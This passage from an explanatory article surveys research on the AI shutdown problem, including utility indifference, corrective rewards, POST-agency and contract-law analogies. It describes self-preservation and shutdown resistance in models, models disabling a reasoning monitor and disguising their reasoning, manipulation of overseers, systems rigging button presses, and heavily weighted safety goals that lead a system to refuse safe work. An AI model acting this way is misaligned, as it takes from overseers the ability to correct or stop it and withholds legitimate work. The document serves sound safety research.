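3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other systems, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Researchers still disagree about this list. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third requirement, because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably should encourage people to shut it down.

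Writing U_S is also harder than it looks. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system halfway through constructing a building. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery the moment someone presses the button, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has built, part of it must keep running for hours or days. They assume the programmers have solved this problem, and ask whether compensation would work even then.

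### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest approach is to give the system a fixed number of points, c, for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose a system managing a construction project will score 100 points if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. The system can write reassuring reports, which would cut that chance to 10% but delay the project and lower the 100 points to 98. It can instead write alarming reports, which would cause the same delay and loss of points but raise the chance to 90%.

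| Reward for shutting down | Average score with ordinary reports | With reassuring reports | With alarming reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 88.2 | 9.8 |
| 80 | 90 | 96.2 | 81.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 99.8 |
| 120 | 110 | 100.2 | 117.8 |

The system does best with ordinary reports only when the reward is close to 100. Soares and colleagues prove the general result. Let p be the chance of a press if the system doesn't interfere, δ the change in that chance if it does, χ the cost of interfering, and v the score it can still get after paying that cost. By preventing a press, it gains

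δ(v − c) − (1 − p)χ.

The system gains from preventing a press if the reward c is low enough, however large the loss χ from misleading reports (the paper's Theorem 1). Its gain from causing a press is δ(c − v) − (1 − p)χ, which is positive if c is high enough (Theorem 2). In the example, the system interferes if the reward is below 95.5 or above 100.5. If misleading reports lose it only 0.1 points instead of 2, the safe range shrinks to between about 99.8 and 100.03.

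*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) showed the same pattern in a simulated car factory. A system earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, after which it does best by building electric cars. It can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. The system lobbied for a later press when an electric car built after the press was worth 1.5 points, for an earlier press at 2.5 points, and not at all at 2 points. Holtman tested values half a point apart, and since lobbying reduced output by a tenth, values slightly above or below 2 would probably have prevented it too.

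Soares and colleagues imagine a system that wins the lottery, which makes its fixed reward for shutting down too low. If the money raises the construction system's expected score from 100 to 150 and the reward stays at 100, the system again benefits from making reassuring reports, which raise its average score from 125 to 143.2. If a supplier goes bankrupt instead and the expected score falls to 60, alarming reports raise the average from 80 to 95.8.

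Holtman notes that if people set the reward when they press the button, the system would have a reason to lobby them about the amount. He credits Armstrong with the insight that the system can instead calculate, at that point, the reward that would make it indifferent to being shut down.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's formula to their model. If nobody presses the button, the system's score is U_N. If somebody does, its score is U_S plus a correction term:

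f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

Here a is the system's first action, and E[ … ] is the average score it expects. The first part is the score it expects from its normal work if it takes action a and nobody presses the button, which compensates it for the work it loses. The second part is the score it expects from shutting down if somebody presses the button after action a. This is subtracted because the system gets it anyway, just as a court would deduct the caterer's earnings from a replacement job.

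To see the effect, take the average over both cases:

E[U; a] = P(not pressed; a) × E[U_N | not pressed; a] + P(pressed; a) × (E[U_S | pressed; a] + f(a)).

Substituting for f(a), the two E[U_S | pressed; a] terms cancel, so the bracket becomes E[U_N | not pressed; a]. The two probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

E[U; a] = E[U_N | not pressed; a].

The probability of a press has dropped out of the calculation, so the system chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button, even though it knows somebody may. Once somebody does, f(a) is fixed, so the best final action is the one with the highest U_S, and the system shuts down.

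Suppose a clean shutdown is worth 10 points under U_S. If the construction system writes ordinary reports, the correction is 90 and it scores 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it writes misleading reports of either kind, the correction is 88 and it scores 98 whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to write them, however small the loss. After a lottery win, the correction rises to match the system's new prospects. The drawback of a tracking payment is that, in a longer-running version, designers would need a separate correction for every sequence of events the system might experience.

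Armstrong and O'Rourke state explicitly that the averages must also be the system's own estimates, even if they are wrong. If the designers expect the project to earn 90 points and base the correction on that, but the system expects 100, it will count shutdown as a loss of 10 points. A court can reject a claimant's figures and still award what it considers a fair sum, but compensation meant to remove a system's incentives has to match the system's estimates.

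### The coin and the mechanical arm

In Armstrong's version, the system can't influence the event that determines its compensation. Soares and colleagues show how the system could exploit its influence over whether somebody presses a button.

A system will score 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the system just watches, its average score is 5. But it can build a mechanical arm that presses the system's shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

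| First action | Score after heads | Score after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10, as compensation for shutdown | 10 |

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed; a] is 10. The correction gives the system that amount after tails too. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it doubles the system's score, so the trick with the losing lottery ticket works here.

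The same incentive can make a system reckless. Suppose it can choose between a safe plan worth 100 points and a gamble with a 1% chance of 1,000 points and a 99% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 10 points on average. But if the system can arrange for someone to shut it down whenever the gamble fails, it values the gamble at 1,000 points.

A system that can't reach its own shutdown button could commit to doing something destructive after every disappointing result, so that its programmers would press the button. If the programmers are likely to shut the system down whenever it gets a result it values highly, it also has a reason to change their habits, because those shutdowns remove good outcomes from the average that sets its compensation. The correction therefore fails the second and third requirements, even though it removes the incentive to write misleading reports.

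Soares and colleagues thought this problem might be fixable. They compared the system to someone who avoids bad news as if that would prevent the bad event, reasoning that philosophers have long criticised.

### Machines that will not stop

They thought another failure would be harder to fix. The construction system has to write software for its cranes and diggers, and it can take extra care to make them stop safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. Suppose this care would reduce its normal score from 100 to 99. Without it, the machines would keep running after a press, which U_S scores at −1,000.

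| Software | Normal score if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop safely | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Machines keep running | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The system doesn't try to limit the damage from a shutdown. The worse the shutdown would be, the more the correction adds, so no penalty in U_S can change its choice. By Theorem 6, the system will accept any amount of damage after the shutdown button is pressed in exchange for any gain in its normal work, however small. Its compensation covers the damage, just as expectation damages covered the nightclub owner's extra posters.

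*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game. You divide $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one you get. Before the toss, the attendant tops up the blue box to match the red one. Your best strategy is to put all $100 in the red box, because any money in the blue box is wasted. A system with the correction term treats a safe shutdown the way you would treat the blue box.

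The reference site Arbital credits the general argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, two of Soares's co-authors, and traces the problem to the minus sign in the correction. Anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the payment by the same amount. Designers could make the system ignore this increase when it plans. But then it would judge its future decisions using one correction while knowing that it would later use another, which would give it a reason to interfere with those decisions.

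Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's version avoids this failure, though it can still lead a system to take bad gambles. In his own paper from the same year, Armstrong accepts that a system indifferent to its off button may dismantle the button for raw materials, and concludes that designers need to combine indifference with more active measures.

*Human Control* identifies assumptions under which utility indifference would be enough. While pursuing its normal goal, the system must leave the overseer able to recognise when shutdown is needed. It must still be able to obey later, whatever it did earlier, which excludes cases where it could start a crane that can't be stopped. Each instruction must always have some chance of being given, and shutting down must never leave the overseer worse off than a neutral baseline.

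The first assumption can easily fail. In one of the paper's examples, the normal goal rewards a system for manipulating its overseer, who may then not ask for a shutdown when one is needed. A utility-indifferent system manipulates the overseer and then obeys whatever instruction it gets, even though the overseer would do better on average to have it shut down. The correction removes only the incentive to manipulate the overseer's decision about the shutdown button, so the system still has reason to manipulate the overseer when that serves its normal goal.

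### Paying a system to change goals

Shutting down is one of many changes that people might want to make to a system. Armstrong's 2015 paper extends the idea to a system that pursues one goal, u, until it receives a signal to pursue another, v. At the switch, its score becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

When a signal changes an AI system's goal, the compensation subtracts what the system expects to gain from the new goal and adds what it would have expected from the old one, so the system has no reason to seek or resist the signal. But until the signal arrives, the system gives no weight to the new goal. A system that grows tomatoes today and will have to grow cucumbers tomorrow would pull up every cucumber seedling to make room for one more tomato. Armstrong calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but he accepts that people may not like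 the result.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call such payments corrective rewards. They show that ignoring a future goal can be useful with the example of a robot that gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink. Half the people at the door are old enough, and the robot can tell from their looks two times out of three. Human staff check 1% of the people and penalise the robot for mistakes. Later, the robot serves drinks and earns a point for each one it serves to someone with a wristband.

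| Who gets a wristband | Average score per person from both jobs | With the corrective reward |
|---|---|---|
| People who look old enough | 0.497 | −0.0033 |
| Everyone | 0.990 | −0.0050 |

Without the correction, the robot nearly doubles its score by giving everyone a wristband. The correction cancels what the robot expects to earn at the bar, so only the penalties at the door matter, and it does better by judging people's ages. Once it moves to the bar, it serves drinks as before.

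Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that this arrangement is unstable. A system that deleted the correction would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so it has no reason to keep the correction in place if it can rewrite its own code. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward, which would make the correction more stable. They expect the system would probably still behave properly if the uncancelled share were small enough.

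The wristband robot could keep only a very small share of its expected earnings at the bar. If it kept a share s, giving everyone a wristband would gain it about 0.495s and add about 0.0017 to its penalties, so it would go back to doing this once s exceeded about 0.34%. More frequent checks at the door would allow a larger share, but a designer would need to know the robot's opportunities well to choose a safe figure.

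*Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) describes every indifference method as a compensatory reward equal to the value a system expects before a change minus the value it expects afterwards. Some systems learn in a way that already ignores interruptions, so the two values are equal and the reward is zero.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points by going through a lobby and 8 by taking a back corridor, but guards stop it in the lobby half the time, which leaves it with nothing. A robot that learns from its average results will value the lobby at 5 points and start avoiding it, so it needs a correction of 5 points. A robot that uses Q-learning, a common method that values each situation by the best action available there, will still value the lobby at 10 and keep using it, so it needs no correction.

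This is encouraging for simple learning systems, but Arbital argues that it depends on the system not accounting for interruptions. The Q-learning robot's method assumes that it will always take the best action, so it doesn't avoid the guards. A more general AI would probably understand that people can interrupt it and that this would affect its goals.

### When nothing breaks the tie

Even if designers get the correction exactly right, a system that values two options equally has no reason to prefer the safe one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that a lot can depend on what breaks the tie. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which an AI learns what a person wants by observing them.

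In the paper's main example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the system's goal. In half of those cases, the system does something that loses the user 50 points. The average loss is 2.5 points, more than the user could gain when everything works. If the user can reliably shut the system down, they can avoid this loss and gain 0.9 points on average.

If the system's compensation covers only what it would expect after reaching the button, it will go to the button, where the user can stop it, as long as avoiding the button would bring even a trivial loss. If avoiding the button would instead bring a trivial gain, perhaps from reusing the button's parts, the system will stay away, and the user can no longer expect to be better off. According to the paper, a gain is just as realistic as a loss.

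If the reward were based on what the system would get by avoiding shutdown, and were constantly updated, the system would be exactly indifferent between going to the button and avoiding it. But its goal would no longer determine which it does, so the paper concludes that its choice would often be undefined.

The problem is narrower in the model of Soares and colleagues, where the system still ranks its first actions by how well they serve its normal goal. A tie arises only between actions that serve that goal equally well. The construction system will leave the button unprotected if protecting it would hinder that goal at all. If protecting the button makes no difference to that goal, the theory doesn't determine what the system will do.

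The system could follow the user's wishes whenever it is indifferent. However, accurate compensation makes it indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative whenever it has the option to shut down. It would therefore have to defer to the user at every such moment, and whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown. The paper points out that this defeats the purpose of giving the system autonomy. Later proposals, including *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), suggest other ways to make a system accept changes to its goals.

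## Can shutdown compensation be repaired or replaced?

The system with the mechanical arm doubled its score because it controlled when its shutdown button was pressed, and its compensation depended on the timing. Some researchers have tried to keep compensation but remove this kind of influence. Others have dropped compensation and looked for a different way to make a system accept shutdown.

### Events the robot can't influence

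Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if nothing the system does can change its probability. A robot that hands out wristbands at a concert door can rig whether a concertgoer has one. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest two ways to base the robot's later earnings at the bar on something it can't rig.

One option is to ask whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. The robot gains a point for serving someone who would have one and loses a point for serving someone who wouldn't. Giving a wristband to a 15-year-old doesn't change the answer.

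The other is to count only customers whose ID the human staff checked, a random 1%. Staff correct any mistakes they find, so in this group everyone old enough has a wristband and no one else does. The robot usually can't tell who is in the group, so it serves everyone with a wristband. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't increase its reward, because staff take them back from any teenager they check.

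| Who gets a wristband | Original reward | Reward based on an imagined ID check | Reward for staff-checked customers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who look old enough | 0.497 | 0.1667 | 0.0017 |
| Everyone | 0.990 | 0.1633 | 0 |

These are average scores per person, including penalties at the door. With either repair, the robot does better by judging people's ages.

Basing shutdown on the imagined check is risky. Suppose a construction system shuts down only if people would have pressed the button after ordinary, careful behaviour. It has no reason to write misleading reports. But if people press the button because the system took a dangerous shortcut, it can carry on, since they would not have pressed it had the system been careful. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this method is no use to people who want actual control.

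The staff-check method does leave people in control. Designers could add one device that very rarely presses the shutdown button at random and another that very rarely disconnects it. They would score the system on how well it shuts down when the first device acts, on its normal work when the second acts, and not at all otherwise. If the system finds the button pressed and can't tell whether a person or the device pressed it, it does best by shutting down, in case it was the device. But if it can tell from the logs that a person pressed the button, nothing it does can affect its score, so it has no reason to shut down.

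*Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, describes another repair, causal indifference, which they credit to a 2016 proposal by Taylor. The system is scored as if someone had fixed the button's position by hand, without changing anything that happened earlier. Its total is its normal score with the button held up plus its shutdown score with the button held down. The mechanical arm becomes useless, because the coin still lands heads half the time when the button is held up. The system also has a reason to build machines that stop safely. In the earlier example, safe machines score 99 + 10 = 109, while machines that keep running score 100 − 1,000 = −900.

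### Learning as if nobody had interfered

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong instead looked for learning methods that need no compensation because interruptions don't affect what the system learns. The delivery robot that uses Q-learning already has this property.

SARSA, another common method, learns from whichever action comes next, including a stop that the guards impose. A robot that uses it would therefore learn to avoid the lobby. Orseau and Armstrong changed SARSA to learn from the action the robot would have chosen for itself, which removes the problem.

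Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that this approach requires a model of the world that leaves out the system itself and the shutdown signals. That assumption may be reasonable for a delivery robot, but it fails for a system that can read about its own off switch. Developers also train many language models by scoring complete attempts, so an interrupted attempt would score poorly unless they corrected for the interruption.

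### The car factory with exact compensation

Holtman repaired the correction term itself. When someone presses the button, his balancing term gives the system

(expected future score from its old goal) − (expected future score from its new goal),

with both calculated from the world as it is at that moment. If the coin has already landed tails, the old goal is worth nothing, so the arm gains the system nothing.

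In Holtman's simulated car factory, people press the button after six steps unless the system lobbies them. He varied how far one round of lobbying could shift the time of the press, from a fifth of a step to five steps. The system lobbied at all five settings he compared when the balancing term was left out, but never when it was included.

But it still plans as if nobody will ever press the button. In one run, just before the press, it gave up ten petrol cars to install equipment for making petrol cars faster, and it never used the equipment. In another, it could have protected its electric-car line from a later breakdown by sacrificing one petrol car early on, but it didn't, and it stood idle after the breakdown.

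To fix this neglect, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points whenever the system's prospects after a button press fall below a minimum. The system then protects the electric-car line and doesn't build a second petrol-car line that can't be switched off. However, the new goal penalises only finished petrol cars, so the patch would not discourage the system from building an unstoppable factory that makes petrol engines.

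He also tried giving the system 90% of the compensation. This gave the system enough incentive to plan for what happened after the press that it built a second line that could be switched off, but it also lobbied twice for a later press.

Bribery is another weakness. Holtman's simulation includes a cat that offers the system free petrol cars if it deletes its balancing term. The system refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its own goal, it accepted only offers of more than 5,004 cars. But such a large penalty makes the system easy to threaten. It would give up two cars, worth four points, to anyone with more than a 0.04% chance of carrying out a threat to change its goal.

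The balancing term also doesn't guarantee that the system will leave the button alone. The system did so when disabling the button lowered that step's output by 1%, but when disabling it raised output by 1%, the system either disabled the button or pressed it. Holtman suggests making interference harder. For example, operators could regularly send a signed message giving the system permission to continue, and the system would treat a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, the system would have to forge the signature or steal the key.

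### Rewarding a system as if it had refused

Hudson's own proposal, first published in 2025 and revised in August 2026, covers changes to a system's goal as well as shutdown. It has four steps:

1. Give the system a free and reliable way to refuse a request.
2. For each action, have it predict the total future score it would get under its original goal if it took that action and refused any request.
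3. Make that prediction its whole reward for choosing the action, whether it refuses or accepts.
4. Add a small bonus for choosing to accept.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a target by the direct route, but there is a 90% chance that people will ask it to shut down along the way. If it detours to a switch that blocks these requests, it earns 9 points.

| Robot's choice | Original goal | New goal, with a bonus of 1 |
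|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 1 | 11 |
| Detour, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept requests | 9 | 10 |

The robot can refuse shutdown without penalty, so it has no reason to take the detour. The bonus makes it agree to shut down if asked. It gets the bonus for agreeing in advance, even if no request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. Any bonus above zero is enough, whereas a fixed reward for being shut down has to be almost exactly right.

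The robot must also be short-sighted, meaning that it cares only about the reward for its current choice. It can still make long plans, because the predictions take the future into account. But if training produced a robot that also cared about later rewards, it would want to stay switched on to collect them. Hudson thinks it reasonable to treat short-sightedness as the default, but accepts that nobody can be certain what happens inside a neural network during training.

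The robot must also lose something by interfering with the switch. If the switch were on the direct route, the robot would lose nothing by flipping it, and the reward wouldn't discourage it from doing so. The same condition applies to interference with Holtman's button.

The basic version doesn't solve the problem of machines that won't stop. A construction system would still judge its software by what it could earn if it refused to shut down, so it would choose machines that keep running, which earn 100 points, instead of safe ones, which earn 99. Hudson's extension adds a large penalty for creating other systems that don't accept changes. The proof assumes that designers can identify every action that would create such a system.

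### Tests on robots and language models

Hudson first tested the idea in a small grid like the one in the example, using 64 training runs for each method. The tile on the robot's route sent a shutdown request 90% of the time. Robots with the new goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one version of the grid and 92% in another, or nearly every time they received a request. No other method exceeded 10%. Robots that had no way to refuse usually pushed the button that blocked requests.

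In another test, robots collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update to their goal. Robots trained with Hudson's reward almost never refused an update, and they accepted an update in 95% to 98% of the test grids, compared with about 5% under standard training. A large reward for being updated also worked fairly well when fruit was plentiful, but it gave the robots a reason to cause updates, just as overpayment gave the caterer a reason to cause a cancellation. These robots often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for fruit that would trigger an update.

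Hudson also gave three language models 64 coding problems that they could solve only by cheating, and told them to cheat. Another model monitored their reasoning, and Hudson told the three models that their code would not run if the monitor caught them. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With a prompt based on the new goal, they did so 1% of the time.

That fall is weak evidence for the theory, because the new prompt instructed the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it. A model that simply follows instructions would behave the same way. The fall in attempts to disguise their reasoning, from 17% to 0.1%, is more interesting because the new goal did not directly mention disguise. Hudson changed only the prompts, so a model trained on the new reward might behave differently.

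### No preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a design that doesn't use compensation. It defines a trajectory as everything that happens until a system shuts down. The proposed system has preferences between trajectories of the same length, but not between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it would rather earn 100 points than 90 before shutting down on Friday, but it has no preference between earning 100 before shutting down on Friday and earning 90 before shutting down the following Monday.

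Having no preference is different from being indifferent. The caterer is indifferent at £4,000, so an extra pound would make her prefer cancellation. But someone who can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician may still be unable to choose after hearing that doctors earn £100 more than they thought. If a system's preferences have a gap like this, designers don't need to find an exact sum.

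Real systems rarely know how long they will run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such a system will add up its average scores for each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is, and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose people may stop the construction system early, and reassuring reports would make this less likely but slow the work. The system would have no reason to write the reports, because slower work would lower its total and the change in likelihood would not affect it.

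| Reports | Score if stopped early | Score if it finishes | Chance of an early stop | Ordinary average | Thornley's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 | 110 |
| Reassuring | 9 | 98 | 10% | 89.1 | 107 |

A system that maximises its average score writes the reassuring reports, whereas Thornley's system writes the ordinary ones because it considers the score it would lose by writing reassuring reports but ignores how they would change the probability of shutdown.

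Hudson doubts that this is enough. Even if a shutdown command has only a tiny chance of failing, Thornley's system gives failure as much weight as if it were certain, so it might use its remaining time to prepare to keep running instead of shutting down safely.

### Training a system to choose at random

Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tested whether training can produce the preferences he describes (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026). They put simulated robots in small grids with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. Each robot tried what looked like the same grid 32 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and received less reward for a trajectory length it had already chosen often.

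For example, suppose a robot has chosen the longer of two lengths on its first two attempts. On the third, the training method multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses the longer one again and by 1.11 if it switches. The robot can't remember which it chose before, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting the most valuable coins it can in that time.

The team also trained a small language model on written versions of the problem. The table shows results on problems the systems had not seen in training. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that a system collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 for a system that always chooses the same length and 1 for one that chooses two lengths equally often.

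| System | Usefulness, standard training | Usefulness, new training | Neutrality, standard training | Neutrality, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots trained with PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Robots trained with A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

PPO and A2C are two common training methods. The team was surprised that the robots were more useful, and suspects that choosing at random kept them from memorising their training grids.

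In a further test, closer to real resistance, the language model could either influence a human overseer, which would raise its expected reward but weaken oversight, or leave oversight alone and do better for the length of time it had. The model with standard training influenced the overseer in 91% of cases, and the one with the new training did so in 47%.

This is an improvement, but a system that followed Thornley's theory should have left the overseer alone every time. We would expect a rate of about 47% from a model that had only learned to choose between long and short options with equal probability. Thornley's safety argument depends on systems that choose at random in simple settings also learning to ignore the odds of shutdown in uncertain ones, which Cullen and colleagues plan to test.

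### Obedient but misleading

Even a system that never resists shutdown can keep people from realising they should shut it down. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot trained to make conversations last as long as possible. It stops when a user tells it to, but it can manipulate users so that they don't want to stop.

The original correction term doesn't prevent this. In their example of the manipulated overseer, the overseer ends up with −0.25 on average, compared with 0 if the system had shut down. Causal indifference leads to the same behaviour, because the system gains from the manipulation even when it ignores its effect on the overseer's request.

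Thornley's design doesn't rule this out either, because his system will prefer to mislead people if doing so earns more points for every length of time it might run.

Carey and Everitt therefore set three conditions. The system must shut down when asked. It must make sure that people ask whenever they would be worse off if it kept running than if it shut down. And it must always be possible to shut it down without harm, which stops a system from making itself indispensable, for example by becoming a hospital's only source of power. Carey and Everitt prove that if a system meets all three conditions, people do at least as well on average as they would at a neutral baseline.

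Carey and Everitt also describe a method that lets a system pursue its task only in ways that meet these conditions. But determining when people ought to ask for a shutdown requires a specification of what is good for them. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could provide one would have much less need for a shutdown button. They hope that partial substitutes for it, such as other AI systems that debate a plan's merits, will be good enough.

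### Safety goals that come first

In 2025, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed making some of these conditions separate goals. His design scores a system on deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. The goals are listed in order of priority, and their weights are so far apart that success at a lower goal can't make up for failure at a higher one. A chatbot with this design would have a direct reason not to mislead its users, even if misleading them would keep them talking longer.

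Nayebi proves that the chance of breaking a safety goal stays limited even if the system learns each score slightly wrong. But large weights can also make the system too cautious. Suppose the task is worth at most 1 point and failing to defer loses 1,000. The system will give up the task to avoid any chance of failing to defer above 0.1%. If it overestimates that chance by 0.1 percentage points, it may refuse perfectly safe work.

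*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates shutdown from the task. It divides each action's effects into two parts, whether the system shuts down and everything else, and requires that preferences about one part not depend on the other. A lottery win that doubled the value of the construction project would then not change whether the system preferred to shut down. Designers using compensation would have to increase it to match the project's new value.

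### The cost of a system that accepts shutdown

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make systems worse at their work. One of his concerns is that tests of Thornley's design measure usefulness relative to the length of time a system chooses.

Two language models both scored 1.00 for usefulness, though one chose the more valuable coin less often. In an example from Cullen and colleagues, a model can collect a coin worth 2 straight away, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect one worth 4. The model with standard training chose the longer option and the more valuable coin in every test problem. The other model did so in only 436 of 1,000, a rate that would earn it an average of 2.87 in the example, 28% less than 4. The actual loss was smaller because the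 coins in the test problems were closer in value.

Cullen and colleagues had defended this measure two months before Thorstad's paper appeared. A system that always delays shutdown to collect the bigger coin has the preference they are trying to remove. Thornley argues that in uncertain settings his system would be useful in the everyday sense, because it would act like an ordinary system that was certain it couldn't affect when it shut down. That is plausible for work that has little to do with delaying shutdown, which is probably most of what people want from AI.

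But even then, ignoring the odds of an early stop can lead a system to choose a much worse plan. Suppose one plan earns 100 points if the construction system finishes and 0 if people stop it early, while another earns 60 if it finishes and 50 if it is stopped. If the chance of an early stop is only 1%, the first plan averages 99 points and the second 59.9. Thornley's system adds each plan's two scores, getting 100 for the first and 110 for the second, and chooses the second. Designers could make early results count for less, but they would need to know roughly how likely an early stop was.

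Hudson's design should reduce performance less. Until a request arrives, the system acts as it would have under its original goal, except that it makes no effort to avoid requests. In the grid where no requests could arrive, robots with the new goal reached the target in every run. The loss of performance therefore depends heavily on the design, and Thorstad's objection is strongest against designs that make a system ignore or exaggerate probabilities.

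Whether these designs are worth their drawbacks depends partly on how strongly systems resist shutdown without them. Thorstad discusses experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, which put shutdown above everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by also explaining how to comply.

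A clear sentence in a prompt takes almost no effort to add, so for models like these it may be a better option than a new kind of goal. But shutdown would only have stopped these models from finishing a few maths problems. Clear instructions would be less reassuring if training had given a system a goal that conflicted with them.

Thorstad also doubts that a system must resist shutdown just because it would rather keep running. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a system could prefer to continue when nobody objects and to stop when somebody does. The harder problem is that such a system may learn to avoid being asked to stop, just as a dog that always drops its food when told to may learn to eat out of sight.

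## Which lessons from law and markets carry over to AI shutdown?

Contract law and AI shutdown match most closely in how compensation affects planning. A nightclub owner who is sure of full damages buys posters as if the singer will certainly appear, just as an AI system with the correction term plans its work as if nobody will ever press its shutdown button. The same algebraic cancellation produces both results.

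Let p be the chance that the singer cancels. The owner takes in V(r) if she appears and collects V(r) in damages if she doesn't, so his average gain from spending r on posters is

(1 − p)V(r) + pV(r) − r = V(r) − r.

For the AI system, let p be the chance of shutdown, N its score for normal work and S its score for shutting down. The correction term adds N − S on shutdown, so the average score is

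(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N.

In both cases p drops out. This comparison is an inference from the two formulas and does not appear in Shavell's work on contracts or in Soares and colleagues' work on AI.

Ignoring p is a flaw in a contract, because it leads the owner to buy too many posters. In an AI system it is partly the aim, since a system that gives no weight to the chance of shutdown has no reason to change that chance. But such a system also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown, which its operators may badly need it to do.

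### Two points for a safe stop

Suppose a system's normal work is worth 100 points. It can give up 2 of them for a safe stop, which lets it hand over unfinished work in good order. There is a 30% chance of shutdown, which is worth 50 points with the safe stop and 0 without it.

| Payment on shutdown | Average score without safe stop | Average score with safe stop | System's choice | What it would then gain by avoiding shutdown |
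|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 83.6 | Installs it | 48 |
| Tracking payment | 100 | 98 | Skips it | 0 |
| Fixed payment of 48 | 84.4 | 98 | Installs it | 0 |

With no payment, the system prepares for shutdown but has a strong reason to avoid it. The tracking payment removes that reason. But it pays 100 points to a system without a safe stop and only 48 to a system with one, so the system skips the safe stop and saves 2 points. The payment creates nothing of value for anyone else. If the other points measure what the work is worth to the operators, the operators get 70 on average, instead of 83.6 without the payment.

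Skipping the safe stop can also make the operators reluctant to use the button. Suppose they discover a fault that cuts the value of the finished work to 30. With the safe stop, they would shut the system down and get 50. Without it, shutting the system down would get them nothing, so they would let the faulty system keep running.

The fixed payment of 48 solves this. The system bears the loss from an unprepared shutdown, so it installs the safe stop and then gets 98 points whether or not anyone shuts it down. As with the posters, preparing would gain it the same 13.6 points on average under a fixed payment of any size. The payment needs to be exactly 48 only to keep the system from interfering with the button.

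That figure goes out of date if the value of the work changes. Suppose the system's normal work becomes worth 300 after it has installed the safe stop. Shutdown still gives it 50 plus the payment of 48, so it would lose 202 points. It would give up as many as 60 points to eliminate the 30% chance of shutdown. If the work instead became worth only 60, the system would gain 38 points from shutdown and have a reason to cause one.

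Even when the work keeps its value, the fixed payment leaves the system indifferent to shutdown only if the system has installed the safe stop. If the system could block its button completely by giving up 1 point, it would get 99 points by doing that and skipping the safe stop, compared with 98 for installing it.

Designers could combine the two approaches to payment, updating the amount when the work changed in value but always calculating it as if the system had a safe stop. When the work became worth 300, the payment would rise from 48 to 250, and the system would get 300 points whether or not it was shut down. If it dismantled the safe stop to recover the 2 points, its average would fall to 286.4, so it would leave the safe stop in place.

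This mixture is an inference from the contract results, and it has the same difficulty that Shavell saw for courts. Somebody has to know what sensible preparation looks like in each situation and what it would be worth. That is easy when there is one safe way to stop and we know what the system gives up by using it, but much harder when a construction system writes software for dozens of machines and has many ways to make each one a little safer. The mixture also does nothing about a system that can easily block its shutdown button.

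### Baselines, reports, collusion and errors

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the economics of private information to AI agents. They draw some of the remaining parallels themselves, and the table marks the others as inferences.

| Lesson | Example from law or markets | Does it hold for AI shutdown? | Source of the parallel |
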